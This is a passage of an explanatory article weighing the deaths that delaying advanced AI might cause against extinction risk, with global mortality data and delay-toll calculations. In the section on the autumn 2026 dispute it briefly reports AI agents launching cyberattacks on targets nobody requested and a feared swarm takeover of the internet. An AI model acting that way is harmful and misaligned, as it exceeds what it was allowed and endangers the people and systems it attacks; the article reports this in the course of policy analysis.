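# The human cost of delaying advanced AI: deaths, suffering and the trade against extinction risk

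## What is the claim that delaying AI costs lives?

The claim that delaying AI costs lives starts from the deaths that disease, ageing and poverty cause every day. People who make it expect future AI systems to speed up medicine and economic growth, so they conclude that each year of delay will lead to deaths that those systems would have prevented. They mostly make this claim in reply to proposals to pause or slow AI development. Supporters of those proposals fear that powerful AI could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Both worries can be right, and some of those who take the deaths from delay most seriously still favour slowing down. The dispute is then about how many deaths a delay would cause and how much safer it would make AI.

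### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for speed needs the following premises:

1. Many people die or suffer from causes that better science and more wealth could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would supply that science and wealth.
3. If advanced AI came earlier, relief would come earlier too, and it would reach the people who are dying and suffering.
4. Delay buys too little safety to make up for the lives lost in the meantime.

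Without the premise about safety, the argument shows only that delay does harm. To conclude that we should not delay, one has to weigh that harm against any benefits of delay, and much careless discussion of the subject omits this comparison.

Each premise can also fail on its own. Hardly anyone disputes that preventable death is common. That AI would do the necessary research is a forecast. The premise about relief covers both speed and distribution, because a new drug has to be tested, manufactured and paid for before it helps anyone. Counting the deaths from delay cannot settle how they compare with any gain in safety. The following sections test the premises in turn.

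### What the terms mean

*Advanced AI* here means AI that can do most of the research and other mental work of skilled humans at least as well as they can. *Superintelligence* is a far stronger form of advanced AI. A *delay* means that advanced AI arrives later than it otherwise would have, whether because of a pause, which halts development for a time, or a slowdown.

Delaying new AI systems need not take away existing ones. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and writes about AI risk, argues that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude as before. It also argues that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. If so, a delay would hold back only the benefits that require stronger systems.

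The *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise, in this case the deaths that would occur if AI arrived on its earlier date. *The costs of caution*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, put deaths worldwide at about 150,000 a day, or some 55 million a year. A one-year delay adds only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. Most of the 55 million people might have died even with earlier AI, because a cure did not exist yet or did not reach them. If earlier AI would have saved a tenth of them (a number picked for illustration), the delay would lead to 5.5 million additional deaths that year.

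The *mortality hazard* is the chance of dying within a year, for one person or averaged over a population. About 55 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, so the average is about 0.7%. The hazard for a person in their nineties is many times higher, so a short delay matters far more to them than to a healthy student, who will very likely still be alive when the cure comes.

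The cost of delay can be measured in years of life as well as in deaths. A *life-year* is one year of life for one person, and a *quality-adjusted life-year*, or QALY, weights that year by how good the person's health or life is. A treatment that gives someone ten more years at a health weight of 0.8 yields ten life-years and eight QALYs. The choice of unit changes the answer, because a count of deaths treats a newborn and a ninety-year-old alike, while a count of life-years gives more weight to the newborn's death. Only a measure like the QALY also counts non-fatal suffering.

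*Extinction risk* is the probability that advanced AI kills all humans. Estimates are personal judgements and vary widely. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* (2026), the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the odds within a decade above 10%, and Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The comparison with lives lost depends on how much of the risk a delay would remove. If the risk is 10% and would still be 10% after a five-year pause, it gives no reason to pause.

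### From a blog post to a manifesto

In 2023, Josh Cason objected on Twitter to calls for a moratorium on AI development. *The costs of caution* developed his objection into the fullest early statement of the claim that delaying AI costs lives, though it was written by someone who wanted AI to slow down.

The argument is that AI would greatly increase the supply of researchers. A limited number of people work on each disease, so dozens of useful problems in every field go untouched. Once an AI system can do a scientist's work, its owners can run many copies at once, because the computing power used to train a large model is enough to do so. The post cites an estimate that the computing power behind GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, could run tens of millions of tasks in parallel. The number of top biomedical researchers would rise from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, all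 of them better than the best humans. The writer concludes that anyone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI.

That inference depends less on the huge number of researchers than it seems to. The post describes more than a thousand times as much research effort, but fitting the 177 years between 2023 and 2200 into, say, five would require research to go only about 35 times as fast as it does now. The conclusion would therefore hold even if some 96% of the added effort were wasted. It would fail if research included a step that no number of researchers could shorten. One commenter under the post pointed to the covid vaccine, which took scientists very little time to design and far longer to test, manufacture and distribute. Another replied that even with a few years of trials, a cure would come in 2040 instead of 2200 if the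 right kind of AI arrives in 2035. Both can be right, in which case the open question is which diseases have such a slow step and how long it lasts.

Another commenter raised an objection about distribution, which inventing more cures does not answer. The commenter pointed out that people already die of curable diseases because they cannot pay for treatment, and saw no obvious reason why an AI controlled by a corporation would change that.

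The writer has grandparents in their nineties and suspects that only faster AI gives them much chance of living another decade, but still wants to slow down because humanity could not recover from the catastrophe the writer fears. In a footnote, the writer adds that this judgement assumes little progress in learning how to build such systems safely, and that a lot more time would make the writer optimistic. The post accepts almost without reservation that delay would lead to deaths. Its argument for delay depends entirely on the hope that more time will make AI safe, which advocates of speed deny.

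In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented a form of murder. He didn't estimate the number of lives or weigh them against the risks of AI. The accusation of murder depends more on the premise that AI is safe than the milder version of the claim does, since someone who delays a dangerous AI to save lives is at worst mistaken about the odds.

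Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of an AI catastrophe, has also worried that humanity will be too cautious and never build artificial general intelligence. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a LessWrong post, describes an interview in which he spent about four fifths of the time on existential risk and the rest on this outcome, which he thought unlikely but possible and considered a tragedy. In early 2026 he returned to the subject with formal models of when to launch superintelligence. Around the same time Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defended accelerating AI because of its benefits to people alive today. That February, Zvi Mowshowitz listed a new Bostrom paper under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in *AI #156 Part 2* (2026).

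### The dispute of autumn 2026

Through these years the argument was somewhat academic, because few people with the power to slow AI down seemed to want to. That changed in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 172 million views, according to The Week. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

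In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) acknowledges the harm of delaying AI about as fully as opponents of a slowdown do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. He thinks not building AI deprives humanity of these benefits or leaves the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers.

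He disagrees with the advocates of speed about safety. AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he fears that this process could move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results. He also points to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a swarm with similar motives and greater skill could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes "pacing", which gives companies time to make each model safe and lets outside evaluators check that they have done so, without halting training. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making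 AI systems pursue what people intend.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of strong AI. Today's models, he says, can teach researchers a great deal. If this is right, the safety gained from a year of delay depends on when the delay happens. A delay that comes too early adds almost no safety, while one close to the dangerous threshold may add a lot. The number of lives lost could be much the same, since either delay pushes the cures back by a year. However, Amodei doesn't estimate the reduction in risk or the number of deaths.

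He also has a stake in the outcome, as even his allies noticed. A column in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), backed the slowdown, arguing that caution is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It also gave the cynical readings, that the companies may want a cosy cartel with tame regulators or relief from a ruinously expensive race.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei almost at once. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed more cautiously, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), a hostile reply to the essay. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

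These opponents mostly left out the deaths that a delay could cause. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that the United States would lose the race to China. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026) listed the obstacles to a slowdown as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's resistance. Delayed cures rarely came up in the political debate as a harm of slowing down, and one of the plainest statements of that harm was in the essay that called for the slowdown.

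By the end of the year the question had reached Congress. In November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). Democrats then won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), which also cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. A presidential veto is still an obstacle to most binding rules. Even so, lawmakers now have to decide how much delay to risk, and whether to err toward too much or too little.

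On that last point, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of overregulating are "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating. She adds that clumsy regulation will very often just slow things down by accident, and she counts that delay among the same small costs. She treats the comparison as obvious and does not calculate it. Readers who count everyone who might ever live will find it easy to accept, since extinction then outweighs almost any delay. For readers who count only people alive now, "minuscule" is hard to square with 150,000 deaths a day, unless the rules remove a good deal of risk or the extra delay is short.

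Grace says only that, if AI development stopped, she thinks there would be a low risk of it not restarting for an extremely long time. She compares worrying about this to being on fire and refusing help in case you can never get warm again. The economist Robin Hanson is less sure. *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that reliable ways to control AI are close. Hanson sees little reason to believe they are, and the rules could last a long time if they stay in place until regulators stop worrying.

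In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an argument about investment. On this account, AI progress is driven by investment, which depends on momentum, and by Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips. If the boom stopped, investors would leave, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Wolajacy holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The post's slogan, "if no one builds it, everyone dies", reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Moore's law would continue through the winter, so the argument gives a reason to expect a long and perhaps very harmful delay, and much less reason to expect that superintelligence would never be developed.

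## How many people die and suffer each year, and from what?

About 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of around 8.2 billion, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), which Our World in Data updates with United Nations figures. That is 0.77% of everyone alive, or about 173,000 deaths a day.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives 170,000 deaths a day, and the other main counts are close. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) reports 61 million deaths in 2023, or 167,000 a day. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a large research project led from the University of Washington, gives a slightly lower figure for the same year of 60.1 million, or 165,000 a day (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for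 204 countries*). Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives 7.64 deaths per thousand people in 2024, or a little over 170,000 a day. So Bostrom's number is sound, and the 150,000 a day in *The costs of caution* is about a tenth too low. Both numbers cover deaths from all causes, though, including murders, car crashes and the deaths of centenarians.

The total number of deaths worldwide is much more certain than any breakdown of it. Of the 61 million deaths in 2023, governments reported only about 21 million to WHO with a cause, and about 12 million of those reports were specific enough to be useful, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026*. Researchers estimate the rest with surveys and statistical models, and these estimates can change substantially. In its latest round, the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) raised its estimated death rates for children aged 5 to 14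 in sub-Saharan Africa by 87% on average and lowered those for people over 50 there by 13%.

### The main causes of death

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (WHO) |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed or blocked heart arteries) | 9.5 million |
| Stroke | 6.8 million |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 million |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million |
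| Diabetes | 2.0 million |
| Lung cancer | 1.8 million |

Eight of the ten leading causes of death worldwide are noncommunicable, meaning chronic illnesses rather than infections. Infections and maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions make up seven of the ten leading causes in low-income countries, four in lower-middle-income countries, two in upper-middle-income countries and one in high-income countries, where dementia is now the third leading cause of death.

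Most deaths from heart disease and stroke occur outside rich countries. High-income countries had 3.4 million of these deaths in 2023, about a fifth of the world total. In lower-middle-income countries, deaths from both causes have roughly doubled since 2000. A better heart drug that only rich countries could afford would therefore not reach most of the people who need it.

Children under five account for about 8% of deaths. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation, estimates that 4.9 million died in 2024. Nearly half were newborns, who die mostly from premature birth, complications during labour and infections. After the first month, the main causes of death are pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which malnutrition often makes worse.

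The average age at death worldwide rose from 46.8 years in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025). The average is 80.9 for women in high-income countries, compared with 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. These averages are not life expectancies. A region with many children and few old people will have a low average age at death even if its health care is decent.

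The same study also counts years of life lost, weighting each death by the number of years a person of that age could still expect to live. By this measure, neonatal disorders, the conditions that kill newborns, replace heart disease as the leading cause.

### Deaths that existing remedies would prevent

Official statistics sort deaths by disease, but for the argument about AI it would be more useful to sort them by what could have prevented them: a cheap existing remedy, a new treatment, or something that slows ageing. Any such estimate has to combine somewhat mismatched sources.

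Child deaths are the clearest example of deaths that existing remedies could prevent. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that most of the 4.9 million child deaths, so at least 2.5 million, are preventable with proven, low-cost measures and decent health care. Adults who die of tuberculosis, HIV or malaria add to this number, and WHO's rankings give upper limits for two of these causes. HIV ranked twenty-second in 2023, so it killed fewer people than COVID-19, which ranked fourteenth with 0.9 million deaths. Tuberculosis was outside the top ten, so it killed fewer than lung cancer, which ranked seventh with 1.8 million. Adding both limits to all child deaths gives 7.6 million. That sum leaves out adult malaria and deaths in childbirth, but it also includes some child deaths that nobody could have prevented. A reasonable range seems to be roughly 3 to 8 million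 deaths a year, or 5 to 13% of all deaths.

The remedies these people need already exist, but advanced AI could still help by making them cheaper or easier to deliver.

A looser definition makes this group several times larger. GBD researchers estimate that changes in the main risk factors, such as high blood pressure and tobacco, could prevent almost half of all death and disability, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Global mortality rates are declining, but are rising among young people* (2025). Blood pressure pills are cheap, but getting a billion people to stop smoking is hard. Prevention can also merely delay death, as when a man avoids a heart attack at 70 and dies of cancer at 78.

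### Deaths driven by ageing

Doctors write "stroke" or "pneumonia" on a death certificate, so researchers have to infer what part ageing played. They can use several methods, which give quite different estimates.

The simplest way to count deaths from ageing is to attribute whole diseases to it. In *Are we really doomed to grow old and die?*, the science writer Andrew Steele argues that ageing is the underlying biological cause of cancer, heart disease and dementia, and so counts deaths from such diseases as deaths from ageing. He concludes that ageing causes over two thirds of all deaths, which he puts at more than 100,000 a day, using the old figure of 150,000 total deaths a day. With 63 million deaths a year, two thirds would be 42 million, or 115,000 a day.

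A stricter method counts only diseases whose rates rise with age among adults. One such analysis found 92 diseases that together made up 51% of the disease burden (early death and disability combined) among adults in 2017. This figure isn't directly comparable with Steele's share, because it includes disability as well as death and leaves out children.

If nobody's risk of death rose after youth, about 5.7 million people would die each year instead of 63 million. This assumes a world of 8.2 billion people and a yearly risk of 0.07%, which is within the 0.05 to 0.08% range Bostrom gives for healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. Ageing doesn't account for the whole difference, which includes nearly all child deaths. Excluding those leaves about 52 million, which is still too high an estimate of deaths from ageing because it includes people like a 30-year-old who dies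 of tuberculosis in a poor country.

These numbers depend on what "due to ageing" means, which is disputed. Kuruc and Manley use a broad sense in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*. They define senescence as the deterioration that sets in when damage to cells outpaces the body's ability to repair it, and they note that old age also makes people more likely to die of infections and accidents. On this view, ageing is a cause of any death that a younger body would have survived. But a death can have several such causes. A 72-year-old smoker who dies of a heart attack might have survived if he had been younger, or if he had never smoked. Ageing can therefore cause two thirds of deaths while risk factors account for almost half of death and disability, but these shares overlap and can't be added together.

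Kuruc and Manley also claim that senescence causes most deaths even in the least developed regions. This is hard to reconcile with the GBD figures for sub-Saharan Africa. If half the deaths there came at 65 or later, the other half would have to come at an average age below about nine to give the region's average age at death of 37. The claim may hold if ageing is counted from middle age. Even then, poverty probably causes some of what looks like ageing. People in Japan reach the age-related disease burden of a typical 65-year-old worldwide at about 76, while people in the worst-placed country reach it at about 46.

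Two thirds is a defensible working figure for the world, but it depends on the definition used and fits rich countries better than poor ones.

### Deaths that need new treatments

If ageing accounts for 42 million deaths and cheap existing remedies would prevent 3 to 8 million, 13 to 18 million deaths remain. Many of these were from wars, road crashes, drugs or suicide, and preventing them did not require a new medicine. The deaths that have little to do with ageing and could be prevented only by a new treatment, such as those from many congenital anomalies and from cancers in the young, must therefore number fewer than 13 to 18 million, possibly far fewer.

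New treatments are therefore needed mainly to prevent deaths from ageing. Researchers can target the diseases of ageing one by one or try to slow ageing itself. The first approach has a fairly good record. In high-income countries, deaths from heart disease fell by 18% between 2000 and 2023 and deaths from stroke by 26%, even though the population grew older. But people saved from one disease remain exposed to the others. This happened on a small scale after the pandemic, when, according to WHO, deaths from lower respiratory infections rose again partly because fewer people were dying of COVID-19.

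Slowing ageing would postpone many diseases at once, but so far the evidence comes mostly from animals. Kuruc and Manley cite rapamycin, a drug that lengthened the healthy life of mice by 25%. Researchers quoted by SciTechDaily warn that longer life doesn't prove slower ageing, because a treatment that only delays cancer in mice can produce much the same survival curve as one that slows the decline of the whole body. In 2022, the US National Institutes of Health gave $390 million of its $45 billion, less than 1%, to the division that studies the basic biology of ageing. Such a neglected field may have easy discoveries left for AI to make, but no one yet knows how hard the problem is.

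### Illness, pain and poverty

GBD measures illness before death in *years lived with disability*, which are the number of people with a condition multiplied by a weight for its severity. Ten people who live for a year with an illness weighted at 0.2 add two years lived with disability. Adding the years of life lost to early death gives *disability-adjusted life-years*, or DALYs, which measure health lost rather than health gained, as QALYs do. Age-related diseases caused about 138 DALYs per thousand adults in the most developed countries in 2017, and almost twice as many, 266, in the least developed.

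The gap between lifespan and "health span", the years a person spends in good health, is growing around the world, according to the United Nations (2025). More people live for a long time with chronic disease or a failing memory. AI that only kept frail people alive for longer could lower the death rate and still widen this gap. A treatment that delayed frailty, however, might do more good than its effect on deaths suggests.

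Mental illness is even easier to miss because it seldom appears as a cause of death. In its coverage of the GBD results, the Indian magazine Down To Earth reports that anxiety has risen by 63% and depression by 26%.

These units all miss some suffering. Someone who dies in agony for lack of morphine adds one to the death count, as does someone who dies in comfort. The units also leave out the grief of parents who lose a newborn and the daily hardship of a family that is poor but healthy. Extreme poverty should therefore be counted separately in the harm from delay. It also adds to the death counts, because family income, a mother's schooling and clean water all affect whether a child survives.

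### The trend without advanced AI

Health was improving long before people expected AI to help. The death rate of children under five has fallen by about 60% since 1990, and deaths from HIV have fallen by 62% since 2000. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), life expectancy worldwide reached 73.3 years in 2024. This was 8.4 years more than in 1995, an average gain of about three and a half months per year.

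The yearly number of deaths grew by 35% between 1950 and 2023 because there are more people and they are older. The age-adjusted death rate fell by two thirds over the same period, so the rise in deaths doesn't mean that medicine is failing. The UN expects the number of deaths to keep growing for decades, so the same percentage cut in deaths would save more people in 2040 than today.

Progress has slowed, and in places reversed. The pandemic cut global life expectancy from 72.6 years in 2019 to a low of 70.9. UN and GBD estimates show a full recovery since then, but WHO's estimate for 2023 was still slightly below the 2019 level. The UN projects a life expectancy of 77.4 years in 2054, a gain of only about a month and a half per year. Among people in their thirties in high-income North America, death rates rose 50% between 2011 and 2023. In low-income countries, lower respiratory infections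 have killed more than 350,000 people every year since 2000, with no clear decline.

The fall in child deaths has slowed since 2015, so the slowdown predates the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026. If the current rate of decline continues, UN IGME projects that 27.3 million children under five will die between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 4.5 million a year. It warns that shrinking funds, conflict and climate shocks threaten further progress. Where the cuts close clinics or interrupt supplies of vaccines and malaria drugs, more children will die than projected, from causes that are already treatable.

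## How is a death toll for a year of delay calculated?

Most published estimates multiply the number of people who die each year by the number of years of delay. This gives about 63 million deaths for a one-year delay, and somewhat more than ten times as many for a decade because yearly deaths are rising. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A more careful estimate has to account for which deaths AI could prevent, how long the new treatments would take to reach people, and what medicine would have achieved without advanced AI.

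### The simple toll

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that faster medical progress might have prevented. He doesn't show how he got this number. In an earlier exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calculated a smaller one. He started from 63 million deaths a year now and 74 million in 2035, took 68 million as a typical year, and multiplied by ten to get 680 million, or 8.3% of everyone alive.

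The smaller number is easier to defend. "Nearly a billion" deaths over ten years is more than 90 million a year, well above his own figure for 2035, even if AI could prevent every death. That rate might fit a decade much later in the century, when the population will be larger and older, but not one that starts soon.

A LessWrong user who had expected to favour a pause did a longer version of the sum, and it came out slightly against one:

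| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Years until advanced AI | 40 | 50 |
| Deaths before it arrives, at 60 million a year | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Chance that AI then kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from that, among 8 billion people | 800 million | 400 million |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The answer is fragile because it reverses if AI would prevent fewer than two thirds of deaths. Both totals include the same 2.4 billion deaths from the first 40 years, which cancel out however wrong the guess of 40 years is. That leaves 600 million deaths from the pause against 400 million from the extra extinction risk. The user had assumed, as a simplification, that AI would prevent all deaths at once, and said in reply to critics that it probably wouldn't take more than ten years. One commenter objected that the difference of 200 million is only about 6% of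 the total, so tiny errors in the inputs could reverse the answer, but errors in the shared 2.4 billion don't affect the difference.

Bostrom instead assumes in his models that everyone has the same chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives. He sets it at one in 40 because people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With 8.2 billion people, that implies 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The assumption overstates the deaths from a delay of a year or two by about the same factor, but it matters less over a whole lifetime, because today's young people will grow old and face higher risks.

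### A formula with a roll-out

A better formula needs two quantities that change over time. Let B(t) be the number of deaths in year t that AI-derived advances could prevent if they reached everyone who needed them. Let e(s) be the share of those deaths that the advances actually prevent s years after AI arrives. This share starts at zero and climbs towards one as companies test and manufacture the treatments and clinics start to use them.

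If AI arrives in year T, it prevents B(t) × e(t − T) deaths in year t. If it arrives d years later, it prevents B(t) × e(t − T − d). The toll of the delay is the difference, added up over all years:

toll = sum over t of B(t) × [e(t − T) − e(t − T − d)]

On a graph, the delayed roll-out has the same shape as the original one but lies d years further to the right. The area between the two curves is d, whether they rise steeply or gently. For a short delay, then:

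toll ≈ d × (average of B over the years in which e is rising)

The years in which e rises fastest count most in this average.

 

Suppose the new treatments could prevent 40 million deaths a year, and this number stays constant. If everyone got them on the day AI arrived, a one-year delay would result in 40 million more deaths, all within that year. If the roll-out instead took 20 years, with coverage rising by five percentage points a year, a one-year delay would leave coverage five points lower in each of those years. That would mean two million more deaths a year, which adds up to the same 40 million over the roll-out.

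A slow roll-out therefore makes the deaths occur later, but it reduces their number only if other progress is lowering B in the meantime, leaving fewer people for AI to save by the time its treatments reach them. The same applies to a common objection to the LessWrong sum, that even a superintelligent AI would have to run slow trials on human patients. If nothing else is reducing deaths, the trials postpone the benefit by the same amount with or without the pause.

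Barnett himself gives a reason to expect a slow roll-out. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because these also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He uses the example to argue that medical AI alone won't cure ageing or cancer, and that general-purpose AI is needed to build everything around the cure. The example makes his "rapid medical advances" harder to believe, but it doesn't by itself mean his death toll is too high.

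Economists have used similar reasoning for income. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) imagine an economy that stops innovating for one year and then resumes the same projects. It reaches every later level of productivity a year late. With American growth of about 1.8% a year, people are about 1.8% poorer in every future year than they would have been. If innovations spread slowly, the loss starts later, which reduces its value only because the calculation discounts later income. The loss of income continues for as long as growth does, whereas the deaths from an AI delay stop once the treatments have reached everyone.

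Discounting deaths is harder to justify than discounting money, since it is not clear why a death in 2050 should matter less than one in 2030. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, offers a reason that doesn't depend on caring less about later people. He models a one-year pause in all science, whose effects appear only after a long lag. Each year there is some chance that AI, war or collapse changes the world so much that past trends no longer help predict those effects. He therefore gives later effects less weight. This reason is even stronger for estimates of deaths from delaying AI, which assume that science is transformed but often keep hospitals, drug trials and causes of death much as they are now.

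### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 62 million people die each year and that advances derived from AI could eventually prevent 60% of these deaths, or 37.2 million. Suppose also that other progress removes 1% of the preventable deaths each year, and that the benefit of AI arrives gradually, reaching half its eventual level 20 years after AI arrives.

After 20 years of other progress, about 82% of the preventable deaths (0.99^20) remain, or 30.4 million. Each year of delay therefore results in about 30 million deaths, roughly half the simple toll, spread over decades. How widely they are spread has little effect on the total. If coverage rises evenly from zero to full over 40 years, instead of jumping at year 20, the toll is 30.6 million.

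Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Deaths per year of delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 30 million |
| AI could prevent 30% of deaths | 15 million |
| AI could prevent 90% of deaths | 46 million |
| Other progress removes none of them | 37 million |
| Other progress removes 3% a year | 20 million |
| Roll-out centred 5 years after arrival | 35 million |
| Roll-out centred 40 years after arrival | 25 million |
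| A 2% chance each year that the forecast stops applying | 20 million |

The toll depends most on the share of deaths that AI could prevent, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. The timing of the roll-out matters less, and has no effect if other progress prevents none of these deaths. Several inputs could also be wrong at once. The toll falls to about 5.5 million if the preventable share is 30%, other progress is 3% a year and the roll-out is centred at 40 years, and it rises to 56 million if the share is 90% and there is no other progress.

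The 1% a year for other progress is plausible, since the age-adjusted death rate fell by two thirds between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.5% a year. Using 1.5% would give a toll of 27 or 28 million. But if a growing and ageing population adds 1% a year to preventable deaths, this roughly cancels the other progress and the toll goes back up to 37 million. The example also assumes that everyone who needs the treatments eventually gets them. If a fifth never do, the toll drops to 24 million.

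Over a longer delay, other progress has more time to reduce deaths. In the example, a ten-year delay causes about 290 million deaths, which is slightly less than ten times the one-year toll and less than half of the 680 million that simple multiplication gives.

Much faster medical progress without advanced AI would change the result far more. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years at today's rates, because five years at the full risk plus 45 years at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years at the full risk. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then time to spread. He gives no probability that such a breakthrough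 will come some other way, though the death toll of a long delay depends heavily on it.

### Postponed deaths and years of life

So far, "preventing" a death has meant preventing it in a particular year. The person still dies later, and how much later depends on whether the treatment targets one disease or ageing.

An 85-year-old in a rich country who is cured of cancer can expect to live perhaps six more years, because the risks of dying from heart disease, dementia and pneumonia keep rising with age. Demographers call these *competing causes of death*. If AI cured only cancer, yearly deaths would fall at first, then climb again as the people it had saved died of other causes. Adding up the deaths it prevented each year would give a large total, even though many of those people would have gained only a few years.

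Estimates of how much eliminating a whole disease would raise life expectancy are surprisingly low. Using American death records from around 1990, the National Center for Health Statistics estimated that eliminating cancer would raise life expectancy by about three years. Eliminating major cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, would raise it by almost seven.

As a rule of thumb, an adult's risk of dying doubles every eight years. If cancer accounts for a quarter of that risk, curing it would give each person the risk of someone a little over three years younger and extend their life by about that much. Halving the risk from every cause at every age would add only eight years. Gaining 20 years would require removing more than 80% of the risk at every age.

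Bostrom's main assumption is that superintelligence gives people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also considers more modest cases, including a gain of only 20 years, perhaps because the underlying processes of ageing remain unaddressed. Even that gain looks rather ambitious, since curing both cancer and cardiovascular disease would probably add less than 20 years.

Clancy largely avoids the problem of postponed deaths by measuring progress in life expectancy. Before the pandemic, world life expectancy had been rising by 0.338 years each year for several decades, and he credits about 56% of that to science. A year of science therefore adds about ten weeks to life expectancy. At that pace, adding 20 years would take about a century.

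The same number of deaths can therefore mean very different losses of life-years. If the 30 million people in the worked example would each have gained six years, the loss from a year of delay is 180 million life-years. If they would each have gained 1,400 years, the loss is 42 billion life-years, more than 200 times as much.

In an earlier calculation, Barnett compared his figure of 680 million deaths with the combined toll of both world wars, the Mongol conquests and several other wars. He noted only in an aside that deaths from old age are comparable with deaths in war only if AI greatly lengthens human life, which is a large assumption. A soldier who dies at 20 loses most of a lifetime, while an 85-year-old who dies of cancer loses a few years unless ageing slows.

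Counting deaths can also make a pause look worse than it is. If AI were certain to kill everyone and a ten-year pause only postponed this, the pause would cause 600 million extra deaths by the LessWrong method, because people would go on being born and dying in the meantime. As one commenter pointed out, it would also give humanity about 80 billion more years of life, which most people would surely want.

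### Delays that researchers could measure

Researchers tried to count the deaths from delayed medicine long before anyone worried about delaying AI, and the best-known examples concern drug approval. Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that slow approval by the US Food and Drug Administration caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade. He also estimated that the agency's extra caution, compared with other countries' rules, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade. Much like the argument about AI, his argument weighs lives lost to waiting against lives saved by caution.

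Even his higher figure, 12,000 lives a year, is about 2,500 times smaller than the toll in the worked example. He studied delays to particular drugs in one country, whereas an AI toll covers most of medicine worldwide.

Studies of this kind can use data that AI death tolls lack. When doctors abroad already prescribe a drug, researchers can look up its trial results, count the patients who would have taken it at home, and measure how many years later the home regulator approved it. But hindsight can mislead these studies if they include only drugs that turned out to work. Jones and Summers make a similar criticism of case studies of successful inventions, which can overstate the typical return on research because they leave out failures.

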